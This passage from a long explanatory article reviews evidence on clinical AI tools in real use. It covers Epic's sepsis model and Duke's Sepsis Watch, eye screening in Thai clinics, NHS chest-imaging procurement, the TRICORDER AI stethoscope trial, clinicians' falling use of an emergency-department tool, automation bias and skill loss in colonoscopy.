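| Scores before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the bottom row is the one that matters for an early warning, and it is no better than chance. About 5% of patients had sepsis, so a hospital would also get a positive predictive value of 5% by picking patients at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so the usual rule of counting every score up to that moment includes many scores from after clinicians had acted. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspects that the data encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, according to the university's article *Widely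 used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

The AUROC of 0.47 may somewhat understate the model's accuracy. Doctors order lactate tests and fluids for many reasons, so the first such order doesn't always mean that they suspected sepsis. An early cutoff also leaves the model with less data, which would reduce any model's accuracy. But the AUROC was also low with other cutoffs, at 0.53 when counting only scores before a blood culture and 0.55 when counting only those before antibiotics or fluids.

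Version 2 does much better on this test. Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. The median correct alert came 1.4 hours before clinicians acted at Emory and 7.1 hours before they acted at Michigan.

Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. They nevertheless write in their discussion that accuracy did not degrade significantly, which seems inconsistent with that drop. Wong's team saw a drop of at most 0.02 with the same lactate cutoff, so the larger drop may be due to which patients remained in the Mass General Brigham analysis. A hospital where lactate is usually the first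 test for suspected sepsis should run this check itself.

### Which patients are in the comparison

Of the encounters at Mass General Brigham, 68% were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Few of these patients had sepsis, and a model can easily give a low score to someone with a sprained ankle. Including these visits raises the AUROC without making the model more useful on a ward. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

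Accuracy was also lower in units with sicker patients. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most intensive-care patients already have abnormal blood pressure, breathing or blood results, so these signs do little to distinguish those who will develop sepsis.

This probably explains part of the spread between the four health systems. The median encounter lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, and about a day or more at Michigan and Oregon. Version 1 showed a similar pattern in the nine-hospital network, doing worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested such models may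 be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

Accuracy also varies with age. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the sepsis model at the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Patients over 69 had more than half of the sepsis cases, but the AUROC among them was 0.75, compared with 0.86 for all patients. The model flagged almost a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it flagged fewer than 1% of those without sepsis but missed about two thirds of the sepsis cases.

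### Local tuning

Tuning means refitting the model on a hospital's own records, so that it learns, for example, how that hospital's nurses record confusion or which patients its doctors usually test. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends tuning on at least 35,000 encounters. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 from early 2023 and then tested the model on patients from 2024, so the two sets did not overlap. The researchers saw no week-to-week decline in accuracy over the nearly six-month study period.

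Small hospitals may struggle to supply enough data. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had a combined 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need nearly three years to record 35,000 encounters, and some of those records would be out of date by the time the hospital used them.

It isn't clear how much tuning helps. Wong's four sites all tuned version 2 and none tested it untuned, so their comparison with version 1 can't separate the benefit of the new design from the benefit of local data. Tufts used the untuned version and got an AUROC of 0.86 per patient, within the tuned sites' range of 0.82 to 0.92. This suggests that a hospital can get a respectable AUROC without tuning, but Tufts also had different patients and measured sepsis slightly differently. To measure how much tuning helps, a hospital would need to compare tuned and untuned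 scores on the same patients, which it could do in silent mode before going live.

### One result per patient or one per score

Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays two days gets nearly 200 scores. Researchers have to decide how to turn them into a single measure of accuracy. Tuttle and colleagues compared two ways of doing this on the same 31,951 stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model ran in silent mode, and they used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

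The usual method gives each patient one result. The team took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, which means about six false alerts for every true one.

The alternative treats the hospital stay as a series of separate predictions. Starting two hours after admission, the team took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. It repeated this every hour and averaged the hourly AUROCs, giving more weight to hours with more patients. With this method, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

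To see where the difference comes from, suppose a patient develops sepsis 40 hours after admission, and the score passes the threshold at hours 3, 15, 30 and 36, alerting a nurse each time. The per-patient method looks only at hours 32 to 40, so it counts the alert at hour 36 as a success and ignores the other three. The per-prediction method counts those three as false alerts, because sepsis did not follow within eight hours.

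Another weakness of the per-patient method is that staff don't know when sepsis will begin, so they can't look only at the eight hours before it. Length of stay also distorts the result. At Tufts, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so most patients without sepsis went home before the model had much chance to raise a false alarm.

Version 2's AUROC of 0.62 at Tufts does not represent its accuracy everywhere. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 per prediction, also with an eight-hour window, and Wong's team got between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour window. Tuning may account for some of the gap, but the method of calculation probably accounts for more. The Tufts team calculated a separate AUROC for each hour, so it compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Pooling all hours also gives a model credit for higher scores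 early in the stay, when most sepsis begins (at Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours of admission). Staff already know that new arrivals are at higher risk, so the Tufts comparison is the more demanding test of what the model adds.

Many hospitals mute alerts for a time after each one to spare staff from repeated warnings. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely above chance. In the invented case above, the alert at hour 30 would have muted the system until hour 38, so the correct alert at hour 36 would never have appeared. The team thinks early false alerts are common in patients who later develop sepsis, so muting tends to hide warnings about the patients who need them.

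Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts because the volume is otherwise hard to manage. Without muting, staff at their four sites would have to deal with 21 to 35 scores above the threshold for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Muting substantially reduced the total number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. It can do harm if a nurse dismisses the first alert, because no repeat alert will prompt another look during the mute, but it matters little if the nurse has already put the patient on a watchlist.

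The right measure therefore depends on how the hospital uses the scores. A hospital that reviews each flagged patient once can plan with the per-patient figures, including the counts per 10,000 encounters given earlier. A hospital that interrupts a nurse every time the score rises needs the per-prediction figures, but published accounts often give only the per-patient ones.

### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

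*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes another model that was less accurate in real use than its vendor had reported, in this case at two children's emergency departments. Only 0.34% of visits after the launch involved sepsis, so false alerts would greatly outnumber true ones there even with a good model.

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is the best counterexample, because it still ranked patients well at a different kind of hospital several years after it was trained. Duke trained the model on its own patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in care since 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community hospital system in Ohio. The data came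 from 2020 and 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites.

Some features of the test made a good result more likely. It covered only patients who came through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours, which is where Epic's version 2 also does best. The definition of sepsis required an order for a blood culture, so some successful predictions may have come after a doctor already suspected infection. The hospital was new to the model, but most of the researchers worked at Duke or the company Cohere Med, so they weren't independent of the model's developer.

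The study also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall") at every threshold. A perfect model scores 1.0. Random guessing scores roughly the share of patients who have the condition, which was 0.034 at Summa overall. Sepsis Watch scored between 0.177 and 0.252, several times better than guessing, but most of its alerts would still be false at any threshold that caught a majority of cases.

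The AUROC doesn't show this because it doesn't account for how rare sepsis is. According to the preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the four sites ranked in a different order by AUROC than by precision-recall. The Green emergency department, which has no hospital attached, had the highest AUROC (0.960) and the lowest precision-recall figure (0.177). If Summa required one alert in five to be correct, the model would catch 76% of sepsis cases at its largest emergency department but only 27% at Green.

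At a sensitivity of 60%, 16% to 24% of the alerts at Summa's four sites would be correct, so staff would have to check four to six flagged patients to find each one with sepsis. Wong and colleagues found about the same range, 13% to 26%, for Epic's version 2, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Mass General Brigham's precision-recall figure for version 2, 0.24, is also close to the one at Summa's largest site.

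## Does the tool fit the clinic, and do staff use it?

Accuracy figures don't account for patients whose data never reached the model or staff who never looked at its output. Researchers have followed a few deployments closely enough to show how common these problems can be.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if it isn't treated in time. In Thailand's national screening programme, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google built a model that reads the photographs within minutes, and on stored images its sensitivity and specificity were both above 90%.

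In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a field study of the model in 11 Thai clinics, based on interviews and observation of nurses at work. In the first six months the model rejected 393 of the 1,838 photographs nurses submitted, or 21%. Its developers had made it reject blurred or dark images to avoid wrong answers. But in many clinics nurses had no room they could darken properly, so they often had to take photographs in unsuitable light. They were frustrated when the model rejected photographs they thought they could read themselves.

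The study's rules required nurses to refer anyone with an ungradable photograph to a specialist elsewhere, so a patient could lose a day's work because of a badly lit room. Some nurses foresaw this and discouraged patients from taking part. The model ran on distant servers, and each photograph took 60 to 90 seconds to upload on a slow connection. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200. The researchers later changed the referral rule so that a specialist looked at the rejected photograph and the patient's record before the patient had to travel.

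In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in the same programme. The model caught 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who read the same photographs, and specificity was about 95% for both. Of all the patients, 31.5% were referred for suspected disease, an ungradable photograph or poor eyesight, but the study did not measure how many kept their sight as a result. It overlapped in time with the field study, so the model was performing as well as specialists in a programme where nurses were struggling to use it, and a reader who saw only one of the two papers would be misled.

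In October 2024 Google announced that the Thai company Perceptra and two Indian companies, Forus Health and AuroLab, would offer the model to clinics, with a target of six million free screenings over ten years. That averages 600,000 a year across two countries, while India alone has about 100 million people with diabetes. The target also doesn't measure treatment, which depends on whether referred patients can reach a specialist.

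### Chest-imaging AI in England

In 2023 the National Health Service (NHS) in England set aside £21 million for 66 hospital trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals, to buy AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans. The tools mark possible abnormalities and move urgent scans up the queue. A 2025 evaluation led by Angus Ramsay at University College London found that contracts took four to ten months longer to sign than planned. By June 2025, 18 months after the contracts were due to be signed, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools on patients.

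Most of this delay had causes other than the software's accuracy. Procurement staff struggled with large amounts of technical information. Each tool had to connect to hospital IT systems that were old and differed from trust to trust, and the radiologists whose help the project needed already had heavy workloads. Some staff doubted the technology or worried about who would be accountable for its mistakes. Trusts made more progress when they had a dedicated project manager and when neighbouring hospitals shared expertise.

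The evaluation did not test whether patients did better, but it affects how to read studies that do. Any English trust that publishes results from these tools will have managed to switch them on. A trust with an old IT system and no project manager should expect a slower start than those reports describe. Comparing lung cancer diagnoses before and after the 2023 funding also requires knowing when each trust began using the software, since in a third of them nothing had changed for patients by mid-2025.

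### An AI stethoscope in 205 general practices

General practitioners (GPs) use a stethoscope to listen for heart problems, but they miss many early cases of heart failure, in which the heart doesn't pump enough blood. Eko Health makes a device the size of a playing card that records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical signals. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no results for weak pumping, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) and heart valve disease.

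*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a UK cluster-randomised trial of the device. The trial assigned 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 practices with 851,242 patients to continue usual care. Its protocol, published under the same title, let GPs decide when to use the device. The main measure was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses over 12 months. The team also compared how many of those diagnoses were made in the community and how many during a hospital admission, because a useful device should detect heart failure before it causes an emergency.

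The practices with the device did not find more heart failure. Their rate was 0.94 times that of the other practices, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.02, so the result is compatible with anything from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. The place of diagnosis did not differ either. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not increase significantly.

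GPs used the device very little. They recorded 12,725 examinations in the year, equal to 1.8% of the registered patients. The 972 users averaged about 13 examinations each, or roughly one a month. Five practices made 35% of the recordings, according to *From AI hype to measurable clinical impact* (2026), an account of a discussion among health leaders hosted by the publisher Elsevier. The other 91 practices would then have averaged fewer than two a week each.

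Use also fell during the year, and after 12 months 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscopes or used them infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Mihir Kelshiker told Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, that this was because the device added steps to a consultation and did not connect well with the patient record. False positives may also have discouraged use, although the researchers don't offer this as a reason. Two thirds of the patients whom the device flagged for heart failure did not have it when checked with a blood test or heart scan, and a GP who orders several such tests that find no heart failure may well use an ordinary stethoscope next time.

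Hinze also describes a study of valve disease in which GPs didn't have to fit an AI stethoscope into a ten-minute appointment. The study's own trained coordinators held the device. Among 357 patients aged 50 or over, it detected 92.3% of cases with audible signs of valve disease, against 46.2% for a traditional stethoscope. Only 13 patients had such signs, so the AI stethoscope found 12 cases and the traditional one found six.

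### How low use dilutes an effect

An intention-to-treat analysis includes patients for whom nobody used the tool, so low use shrinks the measured effect. Suppose a tool reduces complications by 10% when doctors use it, and they use it for 40% of patients. If those patients are similar to the rest, complications in the whole group fall by 40% of 10%, or 4%.

Detecting this smaller effect takes many more patients. Chance variation in a trial's result shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients, so an effect 2.5 times smaller requires 2.5 squared, or 6.25, times as many. For example, a tool might cut a complication rate from 20% to 18% if every doctor used it. A trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 40% use, the rate would fall only to 19.2%, and the trial would need about 39,000 in each group. A trial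 that assigns whole wards or practices needs even more, because patients in the same ward or practice resemble one another.

If a hospital plans its study on the assumption that all staff will use the tool, and few do, it will probably find no significant difference even though the tool works. Its report should give the rate of use next to the result, since "no effect" means something different at 90% use than at 10%. A buyer, though, often needs the diluted figure, which includes patients whose clinicians didn't use the tool. A health system that hands out AI stethoscopes gets only the benefit its GPs produce with them, which was close to nothing in the TRICORDER practices.

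### Why comparing users with non-users doesn't fix it

In a second analysis, the TRICORDER team left out patients for whom nobody used the tool and matched those examined with the device to similar patients in the other practices. Heart failure diagnoses were 2.33 times as frequent among the examined patients (interval 1.28 to 4.26), atrial fibrillation diagnoses 3.45 times and valve disease diagnoses 1.92 times. StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) points out that the researchers presented this analysis at a conference in August 2025, and that the BBC and the Guardian reported it as a success. The trial had already finished by then, but the comparison of practices as assigned appeared only with the full paper six months later.

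Doctors choose whom to examine with a device, which can make a useless one look effective. For example, GPs in a practice of 1,000 patients might use a useless device on the 50 who come in breathless. Ten of those 50 are diagnosed with heart failure, as they would have been without the device, and five of the other 950 are diagnosed too. The diagnosis rate is then 20% among the examined patients and about 0.5% among the rest, so the device seems to have multiplied diagnoses by almost 40.

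Matching reduces this bias but seldom removes it. A researcher can match patients on age and recorded illnesses, but the record may not include the GP's reason for suspecting heart trouble. In TRICORDER, the examined patients were older than the others and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease. Control patients needed only one face-to-face consultation, which could have been for any reason. The team could link records for only about half of the examined patients. Thomas Lumley, the biostatistician who writes StatsChat, accepts that the difference could be a real benefit but notes that randomisation no longer supports that conclusion.

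Judging by the trial's other numbers, the figure of 2.33 is probably too high. If the examined patients had been at average risk, they would have accounted for about 1.8% of heart failure cases, and multiplying those cases by 2.33 would have raised the total by about 2.4%. But these patients were older and often had symptoms. If their risk was five times the average, they would have accounted for about 8% of cases, and the total would have risen by about 11%. GPs examined patients throughout the year, so the device had less time to make a difference for some of them, but even half of 11% is well above the 2% rise at the top of the interval for the trial's main result. An effect near the bottom of the interval for users, about 1.28, would fit the main result much better.

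When staff use a tool for only some patients, a randomised trial can still estimate its effect on those patients. Researchers divide the difference between the assigned groups by the share of patients for whom staff used the tool, so a 4% gain at 40% use becomes 10%. This works if the tool doesn't affect the other patients. The division also increases the uncertainty by the same factor. At 2% use, the uncertainty is 50 times as large, which makes the estimate useless, so it is more practical to increase use before starting the trial.

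### Emergency doctors and a tool they stopped opening

Use of a tool can fall sharply even when its advice is good. A 2026 study in Nature Medicine, summarised in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), tested SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models, for four weeks in a busy emergency department. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet use fell from 68% to 30% over the study period.

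Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.62 to 0.83). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A doctor who starts a shift with a 68% chance of opening the tool has odds of about 2.1. After four hours the odds fall to about 0.57, or a 36% chance, and after eight hours the chance is about 13%.

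Yesil attributes the fall in use from 68% to 30% to fatigue during shifts. Fatigue can explain why doctors used the tool less at hour eight of a shift than at hour one, but not why they used it less in the fourth week than in the first, unless their shifts became longer. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases it helped with. The decline within a shift might also have another cause, such as a fuller department at certain hours. Doctors kept using the tool selectively, and the odds of opening it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

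Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Specialist consultations were 9.4 minutes quicker with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.077). Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports larger gains from what appears to be the same system, at Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel. The developers credited the system with cutting an hour from the time needed to admit patients and 25 minutes from the wait for a specialist. The article covers six months of use and slightly different measures, so its figures don't directly contradict the study's. The study is better evidence because it had a comparison unit working in the same weeks, although patients in the two units may have differed.

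Short pilots tend to measure use at its peak, and "use" can cover very different habits. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month pilot with 28 senior hospital doctors, of whom 18 reportedly used the tool daily and five gave up after trying it. The doctors held 482 conversations with the tool, and the active ones averaged 2.32 per day. That works out to about 208 days of use across all the doctors, or fewer than 12 days for each of the 18 in a 30-day month, so "daily" probably means something looser than every working day. A useful account would give the monthly share of eligible patients for whom staff opened the tool.

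### Why tools go unused

Systematic reviews list dozens of barriers to implementation, which fall under five causes. The table gives an example of each cause and the detail a reader would need to tell whether the same problem arose elsewhere.

| Cause | Example | What an account should report |
|---|---|---|
| Data and equipment | Thai clinics without a dark room | Share of patients for whom the tool gave no result |
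| Interface and timing | Stethoscope results poorly connected to the patient record | Extra steps per patient, and where the result appears |
| Staff time | Emergency doctors opening the tool less late in a shift | Use by month and by hour |
| Unclear responsibility | English staff unsure who answers for an AI error | Who must respond, and who is accountable |
| No available next action | Thai patients far from an eye specialist | Share of flagged patients who got the test or treatment |

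The reviews are better at showing which problems occur than how often. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025) found 38 studies from real clinical settings. Of the 37 that were not randomised, 32 had a serious or critical risk of bias. Twenty of the review's 37 themes appeared as both a barrier and a help, depending on the study. Fit with the workflow, for instance, can help or hinder depending on how good it is. A hospital can therefore use a list of barriers to decide what to check, but not to predict which problems it will have.

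*Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 16 barriers and 12 helpful factors across nine studies. Half of the helpful factors concerned how the team ran the implementation, such as consulting users early. None of the barriers did, and most concerned the hospital, the tool or the staff. This may be because the people who write these accounts often ran the project themselves, and may find it easier to see faults in the software or their colleagues than in their own planning.

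**Data and equipment.** Poor data quality was a common barrier in that review. In England, old IT systems delayed installation before data quality could have any effect. The Thai study is unusual mainly because the researchers counted the photographs the model rejected (21%).

**Interface and timing.** *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 surveys of doctors and trainees. In 13 of them, respondents reported workflow obstacles, including too many clicks and pop-ups, no link to the electronic record, and screens that won't advance until the doctor deals with an alert. Such problems may be more common than this count suggests, because 101 of the surveys asked about AI in general and their respondents may never have used a tool at work. Designers can sometimes fix these problems. The Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health tried to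 do so by redesigning AI Consult after low uptake.

**Staff time.** A tool often saves one person time by adding work for another. Watson for Oncology needed a nurse to type in patient data, and the AI stethoscope needed extra steps from the GP. Any benefit would go to the patient or to the hospital that avoided an emergency admission. Unless someone frees up time for the extra work, staff will probably skip it on the busiest days, when patients may need the tool most.

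Doctors don't agree on who should answer for harm when they follow a wrong suggestion. In the surveys that Hwang and colleagues reviewed, respondents in Oman favoured sharing liability between doctors and manufacturers, those in an international survey placed it mainly on doctors, and those in Australia pointed to the hospital. It can be just as unclear who runs the tool. At the Elsevier discussion, the NHS medical director Masood Nazir said colleagues avoid digital projects because they fear taking the blame. Other participants said that vendors unsure of their liability hesitate to connect tools to the record, and that staff then use those tools less. These are the opinions of invited guests, but the TRICORDER practices did report poor integration and falling use.

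Staff can't act on a flag if the follow-up care isn't available. A GP who gets a heart failure flag needs to get the patient a blood test and then a heart scan, and a nurse in a Thai clinic needs a specialist the patient can reach. More flags make the queue for these services longer, and when two thirds of the flags are wrong, most of the added patients don't have the disease. Before buying a tool, a hospital can work out how many extra tests it could do each week. It can then set the alert threshold to match.

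## What clinicians do with the advice

Even an accurate tool benefits patients only if clinicians use its advice well. They may accept advice that is wrong, which researchers call automation bias, or reject or overlook advice that is right. Over months of relying on the tool, they may also lose the skill they need to judge its advice or work without it.

Automation bias and under-use need opposite remedies, so reducing one can make the other worse. If managers tell doctors to be more sceptical of the model, for example, the doctors will probably catch more of its mistakes but also ignore more of its good advice.

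### Why a doctor with AI can do worse than the AI alone

When a doctor and a model disagree, the doctor has to decide which is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how well doctors make that choice. The team built CORA, a language model that looks up medical sources and cites them. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. The paper's figures give this breakdown of the 736 decisions.

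| Before the doctor saw CORA's answer | Decisions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | Doctors changed to a wrong answer in 6 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | Doctors switched to the right answer in 110 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 | Doctors gave up the right answer in 17 |
| Both wrong | 44 | Doctors stayed wrong in all 44 |

Doctors were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with CORA. CORA's own answers were right 87.5% of the time, so a doctor who copied them would have done better. A doctor who always knew whether to trust their own answer or CORA's would have reached 94%. Some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the question, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

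These doctors were unlikely to do worse with CORA than alone, because it could have corrected them in 171 cases and misled them in only 48. The risk is greater when doctor and model are about equally accurate. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 cases right, including 16 that the other gets wrong. If the doctor accepts the model's advice in 6 of the 16 cases where only the model is right, and in 9 of the 16 where only the doctor is right, the doctor ends up with 77 correct, fewer than either would get alone. This can happen when the model's wrong answers look more plausible than its right ones.

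### Radiologists and automation neglect

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz (2023) asked professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without a model's predictions. Rajpurkar described the results in a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The model had a higher AUROC than 78% of the 227 radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

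The model gave its predictions as probabilities, which can mislead even when they aren't wrong. If a radiologist is 90% sure that a patient has pneumonia and the model gives 50%, the radiologist may settle on 70%, although 50% meant only that the model was uncertain. In the experiment, uncertain predictions lowered radiologists' accuracy. The AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and radiologists read the rest, seeing a prediction only when they are unsure. Some mammography programmes already divide scans by an AI score.

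The average also hides large differences between radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists who gave a probability for each of 15 findings. Error was the distance from the true probability on a scale of 0 to 100. Without AI, the radiologists' errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. With AI, one radiologist improved by 1.4 points and another got worse by 1.3. Years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would gain. Performance fell when the AI's predictions were inaccurate.

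Yu and colleagues also showed why the claim that a tool "helps the weakest doctors most" can mislead. When they used the same cases to measure each radiologist's skill and gain from AI, the weaker readers appeared to benefit more. When they used separate cases, the link between skill and benefit was no longer significant. A radiologist who does badly on some cases by chance will usually do better on a second attempt, with or without AI, so if a hospital picks out its lowest scorers and reports their improvement, the tool may not have caused any of it.

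### Doctors with and without a language model

Early trials found that doctors gained little from a model that did well alone. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written diagnostic cases, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A later trial by the same group tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and care. Physicians scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 but took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

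One explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to question the model. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of GPT-4 that compares its own assessment with the doctor's and comments on where they differ. Among 70 US physicians, those who consulted it from the start scored 85%. The others scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting it. GPT-4 alone scored 87% in the main analysis and 90% in the abstract. The trial was too small to show whether the model alone did better than the doctors who used it, but a better-designed conversation seems to close most of the gap between them.

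In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 US generalist physicians written cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician answered two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Physicians scored higher with either kind of help than without AI, but still lower than many AI systems alone. Those using GPT-5.4 had fewer than two exchanges with it per case on average, and they often left appropriate steps from its replies out of their plans. If they had added every step it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4's own answers.

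Some of this apparent under-use may reflect brief written answers. The grading program counted any step a physician didn't write down as an omission, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A generalist may do these without listing them, or may leave them to someone else. Omissions of tests or drugs matter more.

### Deliberately wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced radiologists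 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the difference came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who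 read the incorrect advice was probably larger.

Both groups in that trial had ChatGPT, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether wrong advice is worse than none. Other experiments do compare wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below what they achieved unaided.

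### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Growths called adenomas can turn into cancer, so endoscopists track their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI tool. The 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

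This is a before-and-after comparison, and the AI tool was not the only thing that changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out when the study appeared that the centres were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, against 795 in the first. Rushed endoscopists find fewer adenomas, and the study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou also notes that it isn't clear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients had an examination without AI. If endoscopists sent patients with more worrying symptoms to the AI examinations, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

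One difference between the patient groups should have raised the detection rate. Men, who are more likely to have adenomas, made up 45% of the later group and 38% of the earlier one. The fall also persisted after statistical adjustment for age, sex and other factors. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any drop in detection may have mostly involved less dangerous growths.

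Three months may be too short for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill, but their habits of attention can change faster. An eye-tracking study found that endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking it, perhaps because they were waiting for the marks. In a 2025 letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues called the change "skill reallocation" and argued that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse. They proposed regular periods of work with the AI switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that randomised trials should test the effect.

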